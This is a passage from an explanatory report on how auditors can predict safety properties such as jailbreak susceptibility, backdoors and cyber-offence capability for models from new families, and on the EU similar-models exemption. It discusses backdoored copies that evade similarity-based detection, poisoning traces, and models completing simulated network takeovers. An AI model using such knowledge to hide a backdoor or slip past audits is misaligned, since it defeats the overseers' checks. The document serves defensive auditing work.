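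*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) gives conditions sufficient to determine the distribution of labels. They restrict how the features can change, and require that no class's features look like a mixture of the others' and that every class be present in the new population. An auditor who wants to know whether any model in a new family has a backdoor can't assume the last condition, because it presupposes that at least one does.

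### A different judge or definition

A classifier can appear to fail on a new family only because the auditor checks it with a different test from the one used to label the old families. Suppose the classifier is right about 95% of the new models and the new test mislabels 10% of them at random. The two will agree on $0.95\times0.9 + 0.05\times0.1$, or 86%, of the models, so the classifier's error rate will appear to be 14%, almost three times its true rate of 5%.

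Even an unchanged judge can be less accurate on a new model family. If a new developer trains its models to decline by changing the subject, a judge that searches for refusal phrases, like the keyword judge in the jailbreak study, may record nearly every attack on them as a success. A classifier that correctly predicted strong resistance would then appear very inaccurate.

The prediction can also fail when the cut-off for a yes-or-no label changes. If an auditor first calls models susceptible when more than 40% of attacks succeed, and later lowers the cut-off to 20%, every model between the two figures gets a different label even though its behaviour is the same.

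An auditor who has kept the old models' answers can run the new judge on a sample of them to check whether its labels differ from the old judge's. If many labels change, the old classifier was predicting something different from what the new judge measures, and the auditor should retrain it on the new labels. Reading some of the new family's answers also helps, since a human reader will easily notice a change of subject that a keyword judge misses.

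### Merging and distillation across families

A merged or distilled model can take its features from one family and its safety from another. For example, a student model trained on another developer's answers may write like its teacher and have weights close to those of its own base model, yet resist jailbreaks less well than either. A response map would then place it near the teacher, while a comparison of weights would place it near the base. This disagreement is a useful warning sign because the two methods should agree about a model with a simple ancestry.

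Combining classifiers from several families works in a narrower case, when the new population is a mixture of known ones. Redko and colleagues describe a 2008 result by Mansour and colleagues for this case. Suppose every model in family A has the property and every model in family B lacks it. The rule "all models have it" is perfect for A, and "no model has it" is perfect for B. An equal blend of the two rules gives every model a 50% chance of having the property, so it can't distinguish between them. Mansour and colleagues instead weight each family's rule by how typical the new model's features are of that family, so a model gets the rule of the family it resembles. If each rule has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on its own family, the combination also has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of the families.

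Unlike a collection of models from A and B, a model made by averaging the weights of A and B isn't such a mixture. It may lie between the two families and be typical of neither, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply. As with lineage averaging, the auditor would need labelled examples of other merges, preferably made by the same method.

### Traits without an earlier example

When no examined model has a property, every label is 0 and the best-fitting rule predicts that no model has it. This rule makes no errors until a model with the property appears. The auditor can't estimate its false negative rate because there are no positive examples to test it on.

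One such exception appeared in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished it before. A classifier trained on the earlier results would have predicted failure whatever features it used. (AISI notes that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could attack a well-defended one.)

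A graded measure can give some warning before the first success. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. If the steps were sequential and equally hard, an average of 16 would imply a 95.3% chance of passing each step and a 22% chance of finishing all 32. An auditor who made this calculation would have expected a complete attack soon, even though every label was still 0.

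The equal-difficulty assumption seems too simple, however. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its long attempts, which would happen only about 9% of the time if its chance of finishing were 22%. The same calculation gives Mythos a 46% chance of finishing, but AISI observed a rate of 30%. A few unusually hard steps would explain both gaps.

Extrapolating a trend can also underestimate the next model's capabilities. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, and it was unclear whether this was a single jump.

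The first positive label may quickly go out of date. Mythos Preview at first failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. About a month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the 32-step network in six of ten, according to AISI findings quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. An auditor who had recorded one label under the name "Mythos Preview" would have been wrong about Cooling Tower.

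Some of the earlier negative labels are also less reliable than they appear. AISI let recent models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt but stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million. Mythos was still improving at 100 million, so a model's failure to finish the simulation partly reflects the token limit.

Many properties don't divide naturally into countable steps, and a model with half a backdoor may show no sign of it. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) studies a related problem, in which the labelled data contain no examples of one subgroup. The problem can be solved if some region of the feature space contains harmless examples but never that subgroup. Suppose 40% of harmless models fall in such a region of a response map, but only 30% of new models do. Harmless models then make up 30/40, or 75%, of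 the new models, and the other 25% are not harmless.

This calculation requires the auditor to know where models with the property can't be, which is difficult if nobody has ever seen one. It also assumes that new harmless models are distributed like old ones. A new developer with an unusual style could produce the same numbers even if none of its models were dangerous.

### When the prediction should carry over

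Transfer should succeed when the feature reflects the cause of the property, or a direct effect of it, and that link is the same in every family. Both conditions are necessary. For example, training on restricted documents can cause a model to know their contents, so asking about those contents is a sensible way to detect such training. But if a new developer teaches its models to refuse those questions, their responses no longer indicate whether they were trained on the documents.

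Kong, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, note that unlabelled data from a new population don't generally determine its labels. They show that the relation between features and labels in the new population can still be recovered without labels from that population under certain conditions. The main one is that the data come from hidden variables, some of which have the same distribution in every population and a few of which change in limited ways.

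*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) allows more to change between populations. It separates the hidden causes of a label from its hidden effects and lets the label's relationship to each differ. To do this, it assumes that a small set of numbers can describe all the differences. For an auditor, this might mean assuming that developers' safety training varies in strength and in style of refusal but in no other relevant way.

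A fine-tuned version of a known base model probably comes close to meeting such assumptions, because most of the model stays the same. A new developer may change the architecture, pretraining data and safety training all at once, which makes it hard to argue that the changes are few or limited.

Helm, Ohata and Priebe offer one reason for more optimism. They suggest that if modern models are converging on similar internal representations, a specific modification should shift a model in only a few directions. If those directions were also the same across base models, a classifier could recognise the modification in a new family. Their audits can't test whether the directions are the same, because each audit uses a single base model.

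Features close to the definition of the property seem safest. This may be why Lelle's behavioural detector, which looks for phrases that change an adapter's answers, carried over to new base models better than the weight detector did. But the behavioural detector has to run the suspect model many times, which makes it closer to the direct test that the auditor hoped to avoid.

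## Deciding about a model from a new family

Suppose an auditor has measured the jailbreak success rate of 80 models, ten from each of eight families, and has placed them all on a response map. A developer with no earlier releases then publishes a model. The auditor can trust the proxy's prediction, test the model directly or do some of both, and the right mixture depends on how wrong the proxy is likely to be. (The figures for this model are invented.)

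### Checking the distance

The auditor starts by measuring the distance from the new model to the nearest labelled one. It is fairer to compare this with the distance from each labelled model to the nearest model outside its own family, because each labelled model has nine relatives close by, and including them would make almost any model from a new developer look isolated.

Even this comparison is crude with eight families. If the auditor takes one model from each and adds the new model as a ninth, an ordinary new model has a 1 in 9 chance of being the most isolated. A rule that rejects the new model whenever it is the most isolated would therefore reject 11% of ordinary new families. Reducing that to 5% takes 19 labelled families.

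The auditor also needs to know at what distance the predictions become too inaccurate to use. A held-out-family test can show this if the tester records the distance along with the error.

| Distance to nearest model of another family | Models | Families they come from | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 40 | 7 | 25 |
| Over 1.0 | 16 | 2 | 40 |

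Given these results, the auditor might skip the proxy's prediction for any model beyond 1.0 and test it directly. This cut-off is rough because the last row depends on two families. The new model lies at 0.8, so the auditor keeps the proxy's prediction of a 10% success rate but treats it as uncertain by about 25 percentage points.

When a model's answers to the same question vary, part of any measured distance between models is noise. Answers varied in the jailbreak study by Helm and colleagues, which ran the models at a temperature of 1. If the embedded answers to a question have an average variance of $v$ and the auditor collects $k$ answers per question, two runs of the same model lie about $\sqrt{2v/k}$ apart before the map reduces the number of dimensions. Collecting more answers per question shrinks this gap, but adding questions doesn't. The auditor can measure the gap by running one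 labelled model twice.

A small distance doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. The clearest example is a copy of a clean, labelled model to which someone has added a backdoor. The copy answers ordinary questions almost exactly as the original does, so the distance between them is very small, and a nearest-neighbour rule wrongly labels the copy clean.

For a graded property such as a success rate, the auditor might assume that two models' rates differ by at most 30 points per unit of distance. If a labelled model is 0.8 away from the new model, their rates would then be within 24 points of each other. The auditor can estimate the figure of 30 from the labelled models, but a new developer may have copied a competitor's style without its safeguards, which would produce a much larger difference over the same distance. A small distance is therefore not enough reason to trust a prediction, though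 a large one can still justify declining to make one.

### Combining the prediction with a direct test

The auditor now tries $m$ jailbreak prompts on the model and measures a success rate $p$. This rate has a sampling variance of $p(1-p)/m$. Let $t$ be the proxy's typical error (strictly, its root-mean-square error). If neither estimate is biased and their errors are independent, an average that puts weight $w$ on the direct test has an expected squared error of

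$$w^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{m} + (1-w)^2\,t^2$$

This is smallest when

$$w = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + p(1-p)/m}$$

The table gives the weight on the direct test when 30% of attacks succeed.

| Typical error of the proxy | 1 query | 10 queries | 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 0.15$ | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| $t = 0.25$ | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The weights that Helm and colleagues' method learned from data rise similarly, from 11% with one prompt to 73% with 50.

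In the example, three of ten attacks succeed. With $t = 0.25$, the combined estimate is $0.75\times30\% + 0.25\times10\%$, or 25%.

The value of $t$ has to come from held-out families. Suppose a random split gives $t = 0.15$ when the true figure for a new family is 0.25. The auditor would put a weight of 0.52 on the direct test and expect the combined estimate to have a typical error of about 10 points. The actual typical error would be 14.2 points, so adding the proxy would barely improve on the 14.5 points from the ten queries alone. With the correct weight, the error would be 12.5 points.

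Matching the proxy's accuracy takes $p(1-p)/t^2$ queries, which is about nine at $t = 0.15$ and about three at $t = 0.25$. If a query costs a few cents, there seems to be little reason to rely on a proxy for this property in a new family.

The formula fails when no attack succeeds. The measured $p$ is then 0, so the estimated sampling variance is also 0 and the direct test gets all the weight, even after only ten queries. A simple correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when calculating the variance. If all ten attacks fail, this gives $p = 1/12$ and, with $t = 0.15$, a weight of 0.75 for the direct test.

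The two estimates may also not be independent. If the same judge scored the labelled models and the new one, and it misclassifies polite evasions as successful attacks, both estimates will be too high, and averaging them won't correct the error.

#### Behaviour that is too rare to sample

If the model does something dangerous once in 10,000 queries, an auditor who runs 50 queries has a $1 - 0.9999^{50}$, or 0.5%, chance of seeing it. The auditor would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

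The weighting formula can be misleading when a behaviour is rare. At $p = 0.0001$ the sampling variance is tiny, so nearly all the weight goes to a direct test that almost certainly found nothing. An estimate of zero is wrong by only a hundredth of a percentage point, but a model that answers a million queries a day would show the behaviour about 100 times daily.

A proxy could still be useful here if it detects the cause of the behaviour, such as a trace of poisoned training in the weights. The auditor should use the proxy's output to decide where to search harder, rather than average it with the result of 50 clean queries.

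### Intervals that count families

The auditor also needs a margin of error, which conformal prediction supplies without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution. The method uses the errors a classifier made on cases outside its training data, and sets an interval wide enough to have covered most of them. The old and new cases have to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. A model from a new family isn't exchangeable with 80 models that fall into groups of relatives, but the families themselves might be exchangeable.

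*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) proposes several ways to handle grouped data, one of which is to pick one member of each group at random and discard the rest. Suppose the auditor does this with eight families that the proxy wasn't trained on, and the errors for the chosen models are 4, 7, 9, 13, 18, 24, 33 and 46 points. The new model's error is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to ninth among the nine errors. It therefore has a 7 in 9 chance (78%) of being no larger than 33 points, and an 8 in 9 chance (89%) of being no larger than 46.

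An 80% interval extends 46 points on either side of the proxy's 10% estimate, so it runs from 0 to 56%. A 90% interval has to include every rate from 0 to 100%, because eight families are too few to rule out an error larger than any observed. A useful 90% interval requires at least nine families and a 95% interval at least 19, not counting the families used to train the proxy.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, developed a version that keeps every observation. The half-width of the interval is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of this weighted distribution of errors:

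$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k}\frac{1}{(K+1)N_k}\,\delta_{s_{k,i}} + \frac{1}{K+1}\,\delta_{\infty}$$

Here $K$ is the number of families, $N_k$ is the number of models in family $k$, $s_{k,i}$ is the error on model $i$ of that family, and $\delta$ shows the error value at which each weight is placed. Every family gets the same total weight, however many models it has. The new family's errors are unknown, so its weight is placed on an infinitely large error. With eight families of ten models, each model has a weight of 1/90 and the infinite error has a weight of 1/9. Since 1/9 is more than 10%, the 90% interval is still infinite, and adding ten more models to each family would not make it finite.

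Lee and colleagues simulated the drawbacks of having few groups. They aimed for 80% coverage, meaning that 80% of new cases would fall inside their intervals. They used half of the groups to fit a model and the other half to set the interval. "Pooling" averages the groups' errors without reserving any weight for the new group.

| Method | Coverage, 20 groups | Width, 20 groups | Coverage, 100 groups | Width, 100 groups |
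|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' method | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| One member per group | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |
| Pooling | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |

With 20 groups, the intervals from their method were 41% wider than with 100. Some of that increase comes from a poorer fit, because the smaller simulation also had only two observations per group instead of five. Pooling gave narrower intervals but missed the target. Lee and colleagues note that taking one member per group gives intervals that vary a lot depending on which members are picked, although it looks like a good compromise in the table.

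The guarantee is that at least a share $1-\alpha$ of predictions will be covered on average over repeated draws of both the old families and the new one, but it doesn't apply to any particular family. A method with 90% coverage could cover every model from nine out of ten developers and none from the tenth, and an auditor with a model from the tenth would get an interval that looks just like the others. Lee and colleagues cite proofs that no method can do much better in general. If the features are continuous, an interval with guaranteed coverage at every feature value, for any data distribution, would have to be infinitely wide.

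Exchangeability is also a strong assumption, since the labelled families are rarely a random sample of those an auditor will meet.

For a yes-or-no label, the method returns a set of labels. A set containing both yes and no is in effect no prediction. With eight families and a 90% target, the set always contains both.

### Recording the new label

The direct test gives the auditor a first label from the new family. The auditor should record the measured rate of 30%, not the combined estimate of 25%, because a classifier trained on combined estimates would learn partly from its own earlier predictions. The record should also include the model version, system prompt, judge and number of queries. A 30% rate based on ten queries has a standard error of 14 points, so it should get less weight in training than one based on 2,000.

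If the developer releases more models and the auditor tests some of them, the next prediction can use those results. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) adapts Lee and colleagues' method to this case. Suppose the auditor has tested four of the new developer's models and has eight reference families of ten models each. Smaller families are used to train the general predictor. The method picks one of the eight reference families at random, sets it aside, and assumes that the new family will also have ten models. It uses the first two tested models to adjust the predictor to the new family, and does the same in each reference family. It treats the predictor's errors on the other two tested models as known errors.

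The weight on an infinite error is then $6/(8\times8)$, or 9.4%, instead of 11.1%, which is just low enough to make a 90% interval finite. However, the method assumes that the number of models in a family is unrelated to how those models behave. This may not hold, because developers that release many models probably have larger safety teams than those that release one or two.

If an auditor tests only the models that the proxy flags, the proxy's false negatives never enter the data, and its record looks better than it is. Also testing a random sample of the models it clears reduces this problem, but a small sample can easily miss a rare property. If four of 166 cleared models have the property, a random sample of 20 has a 40% chance of including any of them.

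### Ranking models or excusing them

An auditor can use the same classifier to decide which models to examine first or which ones need no examination. A false negative does far more harm in the second case.

Take the invented classifier from the start, which flagged 34 of 200 models and caught 16 of the 20 that had the property. If the auditor can run 34 tests this month, testing the flagged models finds 16 cases, while testing 34 at random would find three or four. The four missed models wait until a later month. If the classifier turns out to be no better than chance on new families, the auditor finds three or four cases, as with a random choice, and has lost little. (A classifier that reverses the true order in a new family would do worse than this, but later tests would expose it.)

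If the auditor instead permanently excuses the 166 cleared models from testing, the four that have the property are never tested. Excusing a model saves one test but carries a 2.4% risk of missing a case. Assuming that a test always finds the property, excusing the models is worthwhile only if missing one case is less bad than running about 41 tests. If the classifier catches half of the cases in new families while still clearing 166 models, the risk is 6% and the limit falls to 17 tests. If it is no better than chance, the limit is ten. Missing a backdoor in widely used software would surely be much worse than running 41 tests.

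The auditor doesn't know which of these limits applies to a new family, since a perfect record on eight held-out families is compatible with failure on nearly a third of all families. Excusing models also gives developers a reason to make theirs resemble ones that have already passed.

Helm and colleagues propose a use close to ranking, in which an operator first applies a defence to the models with the highest predicted susceptibility. A ranking can still exempt the lowest-ranked models in practice if the money always runs out before the auditor reaches them.

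### The EU rule on similar models

A rule in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice excuses some models from scrutiny because they resemble another model. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the safety chapter only. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

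Under an appendix to the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a provider may treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, such as cyber offence or loss of control, and one version of each model.

The reference model must meet three conditions. It must have passed the full risk assessment, with a report sent to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The provider must know enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes the provider does for its own models, and for other models if it has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

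The new model has three conditions of its own:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from measurement error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is higher.

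Providers have to leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error and missing information, and justify the comparison in their report to the AI Office.

If a model qualifies, its provider doesn't have to get it evaluated by independent experts or give outside evaluators free access to it after release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the provider also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. It still has to assess the model itself, so a false negative is less harmful than it would be under a complete exemption. But outside tests can contradict a developer's own, as AISI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol contradicted OpenAI's.

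These conditions are stricter than a proxy classifier in one respect, because a small distance on a response map would not satisfy them. An auditor who can only query a model through a paid interface could hardly show the required knowledge of a reference model. The benchmark condition should also exclude most successors that are clearly more capable than their predecessors.

The rule is weaker on hidden properties. Benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do, so two models with equal scores may differ in how easily a user can get past their safeguards. The last condition covers only *known* differences, so it misses a backdoor that nobody has found. A reference model released before July 2025 may also never have gone through the code's assessment, in which case the provider is comparing the new model with one whose own label is uncertain.

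The rule doesn't mention model families, so a newly pretrained model could qualify, but its most natural use is for models in the same family. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the clause broad and gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it may be able to rely on the Opus result for Sonnet. This seems reasonable for risks that grow with capability, but less convincing for resistance to jailbreaks, since the same safety training may work less well on a smaller model.

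Some developers may write a similar rule into their safety frameworks. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, released a sample framework that developers can copy. Its risk assessment steps include a section on "similarly safe or safer models".

If a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the provider can keep its exemption for up to six months, by which time it must find another reference or complete everything it skipped.

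The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one set of requests covered independent external evaluations, a duty that does not apply to similar models. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A serious enough incident could give a provider reasonable grounds to doubt a reference model, and so end the exemption for every model that relied on it.
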